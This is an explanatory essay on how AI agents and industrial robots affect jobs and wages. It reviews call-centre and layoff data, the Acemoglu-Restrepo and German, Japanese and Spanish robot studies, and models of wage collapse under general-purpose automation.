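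Epoch had also removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes each task that models learn to do, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as they do more of the organisation's work.

An agent can also save time long before it is reliable. Suppose a person would need three hours to do each of 100 tasks, but only half an hour per task to instruct the agent and check its work. The person then does the failed tasks by hand.

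| | 23% success, as in March | 46% success, as in October |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing and checking | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Doing the failed tasks by hand | 231 hours | 162 hours |
| Total human time | 281 hours | 212 hours |
| Time saved, out of 300 hours | 19 hours (6%) | 88 hours (29%) |

Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved, because instructing and checking the agent takes just as long as before. If instructing and checking took an hour and a half per task, using the agent would take more time than it saved, even at a 46% success rate. Open-ended work often takes that long to check, since the reviewer may have to repeat much of the reasoning.

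Price also matters. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That may be worth paying for a leading AI researcher, but not for most office jobs. However, simpler work needs far less computing, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices.

### What has happened to desk jobs so far

Call centres show the clearest sign of a decline. Their worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, a report by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

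Call-centre employment began to fall first in rich countries. In middle-income countries, it used to rise in step with other office work, but after the launch of ChatGPT it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. Only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

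The Philippines is an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). It does much more than answer calls, and it may be gaining work that rich countries are giving up. AI could help it do so. Emma Harrington, an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), suggests that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers.

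The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. As Lichtenberg notes, the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink when people leave. Goldman also modeled the net effect and estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. A year at that rate would remove less than 0.1% of American jobs.

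Young workers seem to have been affected more. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Firms can cause such a gap by hiring fewer graduates, so the figure does not mean that employers dismissed 19% of these workers.

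Goldman's research on displaced workers found that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### How much of this did AI cause?

The layoff count is the weakest evidence that AI is causing job losses, because it depends on what companies choose to announce. Lichtenberg cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Agents became more capable over those five months, so AI's abilities can't explain the 97% fall. A company may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. It may also cut staff to pay for AI, in which case people lose their jobs even though AI does none of their work.

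Outside manufacturing, Goldman also found that industries with more AI use have weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. The link is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but something else could cause both. Technology firms, for example, adopted AI early and had also hired too many people during the pandemic. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that there is still little evidence of productivity gains at work, which counts against the view that AI is already replacing large numbers of people.

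Revelio's evidence is more convincing because it compares call centres with other office work in the same countries, which rules out a general slump in office jobs as the cause. The cause could still be something else specific to call centres, such as customers increasingly solving problems themselves through websites and apps.

The Stanford lab's earlier study, from 2025, compared workers within the same firms and found a 13% relative decline in employment for the most exposed young workers. A fall in a firm's sales can't easily explain that gap, because it would affect exposed and unexposed staff alike, but a decision to move junior programming abroad could.

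A 2023 study led by Erik Brynjolfsson gives better evidence of cause. More than 5,000 customer support agents received an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised productivity by 14% on average. With that gain, a call centre could handle the same number of calls with about 12% fewer people, or keep everyone and handle 14% more calls. The effect on jobs therefore can't be worked out from productivity alone, because it also depends on how many calls there are to answer.

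AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level desk jobs and contributed to the decline in call centres. The evidence for a large effect on total employment is weak so far. Only 25% of American workplaces use AI, so the data mostly come from an early stage of adoption.

### Why the order matters for forecasts

General-purpose machines may first affect different occupations from those that factory robots affected. Factory robots mainly did welding, assembly and materials handling in plants where the same part arrives thousands of times. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, where the work varies but is done on a computer.

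A forecaster who used robot density to find the places most vulnerable to job loss would therefore look at the factory towns of South Korea and Germany, and could miss call-centre cities such as Manila. Even within one car company, robots may already have replaced the welders, while AI agents begin to do the work of accounts clerks and of the engineers who program the robots. So far, neither robots nor AI agents have posed much threat to the jobs of electricians who repair old machines in cramped spaces.

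How long the electrician's advantage lasts depends partly on which explanation of Moravec's paradox is right. If manual skill is hard for machines because it took so long to evolve, the electrician may be safe for many decades. If the main obstacle is a shortage of examples, practice and robot bodies, companies can reduce it by spending money, and the advantage is probably temporary.

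## What did industrial robots do to employment and wages?

Economists have used decades of data on factory robots to estimate how they affected jobs. In the United States, places whose industries adopted more robots lost jobs and had slower wage growth. In Germany, new service jobs roughly made up for the losses in factories, and in Japan cheaper robots raised employment. Conditions differed between the countries, but so did the methods. Some economists compared local areas, while others compared industries or individual firms.

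### Robots and jobs in American local areas

The most influential estimates use American data. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, and compared changes in employment and wages across them between 1990 and 2007. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered national wages by 0.42% and the share of the population with a private-sector job, not counting self-employment, by about 0.2 percentage points.

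Nobody has a count of the robots in each zone. IFR's data give robots only by country and industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo worked out how exposed each zone was from the industries it had:

exposure of zone c = Σ (ℓ_ci × APR_i), added up over all industries i

Here ℓ_ci is the share of the zone's workers in industry i. APR_i, the "adjusted penetration of robots", is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers, minus the number needed to keep pace with the growth of its output.

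Suppose that car plants add 20 robots per thousand workers and other employers add none. A town with 25% of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 5, and a town with 5% has an exposure of 1.

The next step was to estimate β in the equation

change in employment rate = β × exposure + other local characteristics + error

Their main estimate of β is −0.39 percentage points, and the equivalent for wages is −0.77%. In the example, the first town's employment rate would fall by about 1.6 percentage points (4 × 0.39) relative to the second's.

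Exposure is only a prediction of where the robots went, so Acemoglu and Restrepo checked it against the locations of robot integrators. They found more integrators in the more exposed zones.

### Why they used European robots

A link between robots and job losses doesn't prove that the robots caused the losses. If American car workers won a large pay rise, carmakers might buy robots and move some production abroad. Robots and job losses would then increase together, even if the robots had eliminated no jobs. A recession in Detroit could also affect both robot purchases and employment.

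Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this by using robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. A pay dispute in Detroit would not lead an Italian factory to buy robots, whereas an improvement in welding robots would appeal to carmakers in both countries. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate how many robots each of 19 industries added per thousand workers in the five European countries.
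2. Combine these figures with each American zone's mix of industries in 1970, before robots were common.
3. Use the result to predict the zone's exposure to American robots.
4. Estimate how employment and wages changed with the predicted part of exposure only.

Economists call the European measure an instrument. It filters out factors that affected only American industries, but not those that affected the same industries on both continents, such as competition from China. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to check for those separately.

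The American data are also rather limited. The IFR has no industry breakdown for the United States before 2004, so the researchers scaled up the changes from 2004 to 2007 to represent 14 years. Another way of filling in the missing years gave almost the same result.

### From local losses to national ones

Between 1993 and 2007, American employers added about one robot per thousand workers, or 120,000 in all. The local estimates imply that these robots reduced employment by 756,000 jobs, about six per robot.

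Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people in the tasks it takes over. The remaining job losses, out of six per robot, are indirect, because people who lose their jobs or earn less also spend less in local shops. In one version of the estimates, the employment rate fell by 0.45 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, and manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of this. Most of the rest came from construction, retail and personal services.

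But adding up the local losses exaggerates the national loss, because a comparison between areas can't detect a benefit that reaches all of them. For example, robots in Michigan make cars cheaper for people in Florida, and some of the profits go to shareholders in New York.

Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for these benefits with a model of trade between zones, in which robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by 30%. This roughly halved the estimated loss, to 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The national figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data, and they advise more caution with it than with the local one. An earlier draft (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2017) put the fall in the employment rate at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, so the published figure of 0.2 is near the bottom of that range.

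### Seventeen countries

In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels used the same IFR data but compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They calculated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to countries' average growth rates. Robots also raised wages and had no significant effect on total hours worked.

This result is more favourable than the American one, but the two are compatible. When a car plant cuts jobs and a nearby restaurant then closes, a comparison between industries includes the plant's losses but doesn't attribute the restaurant's to robots. A total close to zero can also combine large losses in some places with gains in others, as a later study of Germany found.

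### Germany

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the American method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. They had much better data on workers because German social security records follow individuals from job to job. The table gives their estimates of the effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

| | Employment | Jobs per robot | Average wage |
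|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | −1.7 | −0.11% |
| Other sectors | +0.72% | +2.0 | +0.09% |
| Whole district | +0.07% | +0.3 | −0.04% |

The German and American results differ most outside the factories. In the United States, local services shrank along with manufacturing, whereas in Germany they grew. Almost all of the German growth was in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security. Some of these jobs may not be new, because when a factory outsources its cleaning, the statistics count the cleaning jobs under services instead of manufacturing. Dauth and colleagues think robots may have encouraged such outsourcing.

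German employers also avoided mass layoffs when they brought in robots, which probably protected local shops from a sudden fall in spending.

The estimates for factories and services are less certain than the table suggests. Districts with similar industries tend to fare similarly, so the 402 districts provide less information than 402 unrelated observations would. When Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, the margin of error for manufacturing nearly doubled, and the effect could have been between a fall of about 1% and a rise of 0.1%. The evidence against a large fall in total employment is stronger than the evidence on how losses and gains were split between sectors.

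### Japan

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found in *Robots and Employment* (2022) that robots increased employment in Japan between 1978 and 2017. They had data on robot prices for each type of work, such as welding or assembly. Welding robots became much cheaper over the period, and assembly robots less so. Costs therefore fell more for makers of transport equipment, which use a lot of welding robots, than for electronics firms, which mostly use assembly robots.

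Adachi and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of cheaper robots. A 1% fall in robot prices led an industry to use 1.54% more robots and employ 0.44% more people. Lower costs let manufacturers cut their prices and sell more, and the extra production needed more workers than the robots replaced.

Robot prices can also respond to demand, which would confuse cause and effect. If carmakers were expanding and bought a lot of robots, robot manufacturers might raise their prices. The result held when Adachi and colleagues used export prices, which depend less on Japanese buyers, and when they excluded the car and electrical machinery industries.

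They also compared local areas, as the American study did, and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%. They put the equivalent American figure at −1.6%. An increase of 2.2% would mean 22 extra jobs for each robot, which seems too many for one machine to create. The American figure would mean 16 jobs lost per robot, well above Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimate of six. The direction of these two results is probably more reliable than their size.

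An earlier study by Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) followed the American approach with Japanese data and found no clear effect on total employment but a positive effect on manufacturing employment, so the difference doesn't come only from the use of prices.

Japan may be unusual. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, points out that the country adopted robots very early and makes its own. Some of the money Japanese manufacturers spend on robots therefore pays for jobs at Japanese robot makers, while countries that import robots pay for jobs abroad.

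Exports may also influence how robots affect employment. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* reports that countries with weak national innovation systems, meaning the institutions that help firms develop and use technology, replace more labour with robots, while those with stronger systems are better at turning robots into higher productivity and a better trade balance. If a German carmaker uses robots to win customers from a French one, employment may rise in Germany and fall in France, but a study of Germany alone would count only the rise.

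### Why firms with robots grow while their competitors shrink

Studies of individual firms usually find that those with robots hire more people. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. According to the working-paper version, firms that adopted robots increased their output by 20–25% within four years and their employment by about 10%. Labour's share of their costs fell by five to seven percentage points. Firms without robots lost many jobs.

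Suppose two firms each employ 100 people and sell 1,000 chairs a year. One buys robots, cuts its prices and matches the Spanish results, selling 25% more chairs with 10% more workers. The other still needs one worker for every ten chairs. Total employment depends on how many more chairs people buy overall now that some are cheaper.

| | Before | Total sales grow 5% | Total sales grow 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
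| Chairs sold by the firm with robots | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Its workers | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Chairs sold by its competitor | 1,000 | 850 | 950 |
| The competitor's workers | 100 | 85 | 95 |
| Total workers | 200 | 195 | 205 |

The firm with robots hires ten people in both cases, but total employment falls by five in one and rises by five in the other. An economist who looked only at that firm would conclude that robots create jobs. Comparing the firm with its competitor would be even more misleading, because the competitor's losses would widen the gap between them.

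French data show the same pattern. In a 2020 study, Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found that only 598 of 55,390 French manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these firms employed about a fifth of the sector's workers. The adopters hired more people while their competitors cut jobs, and overall employment was lower where more firms had adopted robots.

Firms that buy robots tend to be doing well already, as Koch and colleagues found in Spain, and might have hired more people even without robots. The study adjusts for differences that existed before the purchase, but no such adjustment can rule out that managers bought robots because they expected orders to rise.

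Studies of individual firms can show what happens inside a factory. To find out whether robots reduce employment across a whole area, economists also have to include competitors, suppliers and local shops.

### Who lost and who gained

In the United States, the job losses were mostly in routine manual work of the kind robots did, such as machining, assembly, material handling and welding. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the employment rate fell by 0.57 percentage points for men and 0.34 for women. Men mainly lost factory jobs, while women's losses were greater outside manufacturing, so many of the women who lost jobs had probably not worked near robots.

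Wages fell most for people in the bottom third of the pay scale. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found losses among people with college degrees, and no gain even for those with a master's or doctorate. Graetz and Michaels found less harm to educated workers. The World Economic Forum's *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), which summarises their results, reports that robots reduced the share of hours worked by low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled ones, but had no significant effect on high-skilled employment.

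About three-quarters of the Americans who lost their jobs to robots stopped looking for work. More people claimed retirement and disability benefits in the affected areas, and relatively few moved away. The unemployment rate counts only people looking for work, so it excluded most of those who lost their jobs.

In Germany, the loss of factory jobs mostly affected people who hadn't started work yet. Employees in districts with more robots became more likely to stay at their original plant, and about three-quarters of this effect came from workers who changed occupations within the plant. But factories hired fewer newcomers, which accounted for just over half of the fall in manufacturing employment. Young people found service jobs instead, and more of them went to university, but it is unclear whether they ended up worse off.

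Unions may have influenced who lost out. In areas with above-average union membership, the estimated loss of factory jobs was about a third as large as elsewhere, and workers' tendency to stay at the same plant was twice as strong. Dauth and colleagues warn that these areas may differ in other ways.

They also followed 720,562 manufacturing workers for 20 years, comparing those in industries that added about 26 robots per thousand workers with those in industries that added about six. Over the 20 years, workers in the industries that added more robots earned more from their original employer, by an average of 43% of a year's pay. But they earned less from other employers, which left their total earnings lower by about 9% of a year's pay, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

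The effect on earnings depended more on a worker's occupation than on their level of education. Machine operators lost 41% of a year's pay, or about 2% of their earnings over the 20 years. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists seem to have gained slightly, though the estimates are also compatible with no effect.

### Did the car industry produce the result?

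Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry used 38% of existing industrial robots, and that a commuting zone's share of jobs in the industry explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots. A critic could reasonably suspect that the study measured the decline of carmaking in places like Detroit rather than the effect of robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo replied by estimating the effects of car-industry robots and other robots separately. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points for car-industry robots and 0.37 for other robots, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Removing the most exposed 1% of zones, including Detroit, made the estimated job losses larger.

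This is a good answer for employment, but the wage evidence outside the car industry is weaker. When the analysis treats 1990–2000 and 2000–2007 as separate periods, the wage estimate for other industries is still negative but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

In Germany, robots reduced factory employment by similar amounts in the car industry and in other industries, but the new service jobs appeared mainly in districts with car-industry robots. A country without a successful car industry might therefore lose factory jobs as Germany did without gaining as many service jobs.

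### Is one robot the same as another?

The IFR counts a small assembly arm and a large welding robot as one robot each. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that average robot prices were in a fairly narrow range across industries, from about $44,000 to $88,000. They still found significant losses when they gave more weight to robots in industries where robots cost more.

This accounts for differences between industries better than it accounts for improvements over time. A robot from 2007 might do more work than one from 1993 at the same price, and neither the count nor the price would reflect the difference. If so, part of the effect the study attributes to additional robots came from improvements in the robots themselves.

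The counts by industry are also incomplete, because suppliers didn't report an industry for about 30% of the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided these among industries in the same proportions as the rest. Assigning robots to the wrong industries would normally make an effect harder to detect, unless the unclassified robots were concentrated in particular industries.

### Could trade or recession explain the losses?

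American manufacturing lost many jobs to Chinese competition in the same years. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports reduced local employment 2.5 times as much as robots did, so attributing even a small part of one effect to the other could distort the results.

But the two shocks mostly hit different industries. Within manufacturing, industries that adopted more robots tended to have smaller increases in Chinese imports. Carmakers bought robots, while clothing and furniture makers faced cheap imports. Adjusting for Chinese imports and the decline of routine jobs barely changed the estimate. Output also grew in the industries that adopted the most robots, which suggests that falling demand did not cause their job losses.

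Between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived, employment and wages in the zones that later had more robots followed much the same path as elsewhere. This suggests that these zones were not already in decline. In Germany, manufacturing employment had been growing faster in the districts that later got more robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main analysis in 2007 to exclude the financial crisis. Extending it to 2014 reduced the local employment effect from 0.39 to 0.25 percentage points and increased the wage effect from 0.77% to 1.13%. They suggest that as wages continued to fall in the affected areas, some of the lost jobs came back.

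Their main estimates adjust for each zone's share of jobs in textiles, paper and printing, which were shrinking for other reasons and used few robots. Without this adjustment, the employment effect is about 30% smaller. The adjustment is sensible, but because the estimate depends on it this much, the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

### Newer evidence

Research on China found worse effects on workers than the studies of Germany and Japan did. In a 2025 paper, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang used surveys that followed Chinese households over time. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, employment was 7.5% lower and hourly earnings were 9% lower. People who kept their jobs worked longer hours. The losses were greatest among less educated workers and, unlike in Germany, were larger for prime-age and older workers than for the young.

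A meta-analysis by Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 studies. They found signs that negative results were more likely to be published, especially for wages. After they corrected for this, the average effect was close to zero.

That average weakens the case for treating the American losses as typical, but it doesn't show that robots were harmless. It combines firm studies, which tend to find gains, with regional studies, which include losses at competing firms. An average of zero across countries can also hide losses for particular workers, such as welders in Michigan or older factory workers in China.

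### The robots behind the estimates

American employers had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, 70% of industrial robots were used in making cars, electronics, plastics and chemicals, and metal products. German carmakers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014, while some other German industries added hardly any.

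The studies measured what happened when manufacturers in a few industries added a small number of machines, most of which did one task each.

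## Would general-purpose machines affect jobs as industrial robots did?

General-purpose machines would probably affect jobs differently, because displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into. When a car plant replaces its welders with robot arms, the welders can look for work driving vans, repairing lifts or caring for the elderly, none of which a welding arm can do. A sufficiently general machine could do those jobs too. The studies of factory robots measured what happened when other kinds of work remained open to people, so they can't show what would happen otherwise.

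### Three effects on the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks. Number the tasks from N − 1 to N, with those best suited to machines at the bottom. Machines do every task below a threshold I, and people do the rest. If each task takes the same fixed share of spending, then

total pay = output × (N − I)

where N − I is the share of tasks that people do. A new machine raises I and takes tasks away from people, which is the displacement effect. It also lowers costs, so customers buy more and output grows, which is the productivity effect. New kinds of work raise N, adding tasks at the top of the range as obsolete ones drop out at the bottom. This is the reinstatement effect.

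The table follows an imaginary economy with ten equal tasks, six of which people do at the start.

| | Output | Tasks people do | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 6 of 10 | 60 |
| A machine takes over one task | 100 | 5 of 10 | 50 |
| Lower costs raise output by 10% | 110 | 5 of 10 | 55 |
| A new task for people replaces an old machine task | 110 | 6 of 10 | 66 |
| A machine takes over the new task as well | 110 | 5 of 10 | 55 |

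Output would have to grow by 20% for the productivity effect alone to make up for the lost task. A machine only slightly cheaper than a worker won't raise output that much, so a mediocre machine can hurt pay more than an excellent one. In this example, workers end up better off only because of the new task.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement sped up in the United States in the three decades before their study, especially in manufacturing. Over the same period, reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

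### How long people keep a new task

Reinstatement always raises the demand for labour in this model, but only because Acemoglu and Restrepo define new tasks as ones in which people have the advantage. That assumption is reasonable for factory robots, because a plant that buys welding arms needs people to program them, maintain them and inspect the welds, which the arms can't do.

Relying on new tasks to provide jobs is less reasonable if machines learn quickly. Suppose that new tasks amounting to 1% of all work appear every year. If engineers typically need 30 years to automate a new task, only people can do the tasks from the past 30 years, or about 30% of all work. If engineers need two years, that share is only 2%. New tasks appear at the same rate in both cases, but they provide far fewer jobs at any one time when automation is faster.

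The economics writer Noah Smith notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that nobody worked in digital media marketing or as a dance therapist in 1950. Dance therapists look fairly safe for now, but marketing is already one of the fields where Goldman sees AI holding down employment. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in every task, including physical work and any tasks that appear in the future. Reinstatement would not protect workers against such a machine.

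Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model progress without new tasks. They assume a fixed set of tasks and let the procedures change, partly because this keeps the model simple. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In such a model, workers are safe only as long as machines remain bad at some of the tasks.

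### Why the American estimate can't be scaled up

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the US employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A forecaster who expects 100 robots per thousand workers might be tempted to multiply:

100 × 0.2 = 20 percentage points

If 60% of adults had jobs initially, a third of those workers would lose their jobs. But the same rule would leave nobody employed at 300 robots per thousand workers and give negative employment at 400, so it must stop holding at some point. The data can't show where, because American employers had only about 1.4 robots per thousand workers at the end of the period studied.

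Estimates from other countries, scaled up in the same way, give absurdly different results. The German estimate implies that employment would rise by 7% with 100 robots per thousand workers, while the Japanese one implies that it would more than triple.

The machines would also be different. German carmakers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers, but only in one industry, and people could still find work outside it. To reach that density across a whole economy, robots would have to work in shops, in hospitals and on building sites, where a fixed arm is of little use. The number of machines is hardly a meaningful measure for AI agents, since a firm can start a thousand copies and shut them down within hours.

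The effect of such machines could therefore be larger or smaller than 20 points. A useful forecast has to start from what the machines can do.

### When manual work is the bottleneck

AI agents are ahead of robots, so machines may provide almost unlimited mental work while people still do most of the manual work. A simple formula shows what that could mean for output:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/M)

Here Y is output, C is the amount of mental work and M is the amount of manual work. With one unit of each, output is 1. If C grows without limit while M stays at 1, the term 0.5/C approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Similarly, architects who can design a thousand houses a day won't get many more built if there are only enough bricklayers for ten.

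In a competitive market, the pay for a unit of work equals the output it adds. For this formula, this pay is 0.5Y²/M² for manual work and 0.5Y²/C² for mental work. M is 1 throughout the table.

| Mental work (C) | Output | Pay per unit of manual work | Pay per unit of mental work | Share of income going to manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 67% |
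| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.017 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 100% |

An electrician's pay quadruples, while an accountant's falls by 97% once mental work is ten times as plentiful. The accountant would have a strong incentive to retrain. If all the office workers retrained, M would double to 2, output could reach 4, and everyone would earn four times as much as before. In practice, a 55-year-old accountant is unlikely to become a roofer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* projects a milder version of this pattern, in which employment shifts away from mental occupations and wages grow faster in other occupations.

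The bottleneck disappears if robots can supply manual work too.

| | C | M | Output | Pay per unit of manual work | Pay per unit of mental work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI supplies mental work | 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 |
| Robots also supply manual work | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Output is now 100 times its starting level, and under the formula it can keep growing. The electrician's pay has fallen by three-quarters from its peak, back to where it began. The accountant's pay has recovered because mental work is no longer so abundant compared with manual work. But together they earn only 1 out of a total of 100, and the owners of the machines receive the other 99.

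### If one kind of work can replace the other

These results depend on mental and manual work being poor substitutes for each other, but sometimes they are good ones. For example, a technician who diagnoses a boiler fault by video saves a visit, and better planning can save a delivery driver miles of travel. The next table shows the results of three versions of the formula with C = 100 and M = 1.

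| How easily one kind of work replaces the other | Formula | Output | Pay per unit of manual work | Share of income going to manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/M) | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| Fairly easily | (0.5√C + 0.5√M)² | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Perfectly | 0.5C + 0.5M | 50.5 | 0.50 | 1% |

If substitution is easy, AI agents could transform the economy without robots, and most of the income would go to whoever owns the AI. Manual workers might still do well, as in the middle row, but their share of a much larger total income would be small.

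Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. The scarce kind of work limits output only if the elasticity is below 1. The original formula uses 0.5. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of about 0.4–0.5, but that is for capital and labour, so it only suggests that the figure for mental and manual work is also below 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives a more everyday reason to believe in bottlenecks. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

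Bottlenecks also exist inside a single job. Jones observes that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans. If a machine does three-quarters of a job, a worker can spend all day on the remaining quarter and get through up to four times as many cases, which may raise their pay if there is enough demand. A ride-hailing driver has no work left once the car drives itself, and Jones expects wages in jobs like that to fall.

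Whether machines can do the last few tasks therefore matters a great deal. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, labour's share of income eventually falls to zero in their model if machines can do everything. If some tasks always need people, capital's share falls to zero instead.

Jones and Tonetti expect the last bottlenecks to disappear slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author thinks automation will happen sooner. Both sides agree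 that output stays limited while people still do essential tasks, so they disagree largely about how soon machines will be general enough to take over those tasks.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

The electrician's pay in the example rises and then falls. Korinek and Suh find the same pattern in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, using a model with many tasks ranked by the amount of computation each requires. As computing improves, machines take over the simpler tasks first.

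Each newly automated task affects wages in two ways. Output grows, because machines are more plentiful than workers, and this pushes wages up. But the workers who used to do the task crowd into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. The gain in output has the larger effect at first, but crowding has the larger effect when few tasks are left.

In one of their examples, machines are ten times as plentiful as workers, and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise steeply until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. Wage data from just before the peak would show no sign of the coming fall, so the two-century record of automation alongside rising pay is weaker reassurance than it seems.

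Investment can delay or prevent the collapse because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe a race between investment and automation and simulate four versions of it.

| Assumed pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They grow roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
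| Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but others always need people | They collapse, then start to recover after about nine years |

The periods of 20 and five years are assumptions based on Hinton's predictions, so the model can't be used to predict when a collapse will happen. It does show that a large wave of automation can hurt wages even if machines never learn to do everything, and that the damage may be temporary.

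In Korinek and Suh's analysis, if production needs land or minerals that nobody can make more of, investment eventually slows and wages fall, even when some tasks always remain for people. But if machines can do research, faster technological progress may make wages grow again after a collapse. A government could keep wages growing by limiting automation, but in their simulation the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it would have produced under full automation.

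### What people would earn if machines could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power keeps growing and that computers can eventually do all valuable work, controlling robots where the work is physical. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if an economy needs more of it to keep growing, as with producing energy or delivering goods. The rest is "supplementary" work, which might include crafts and hospitality.

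Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work stays with people because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit. For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy that the machines use. Workers earn AH in total, however large Q becomes. If H stays at 1 while Q grows from 1 to 99, labour's share of income falls from 50% to 1%, but total pay doesn't change.

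In Restrepo's model, people still have jobs and wages, but their pay no longer grows with the economy because a worker can't charge more than it would cost to replace them with a machine.

That outcome may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. But computing power is growing fast, and a machine may need fewer operations than a brain to do a particular job.

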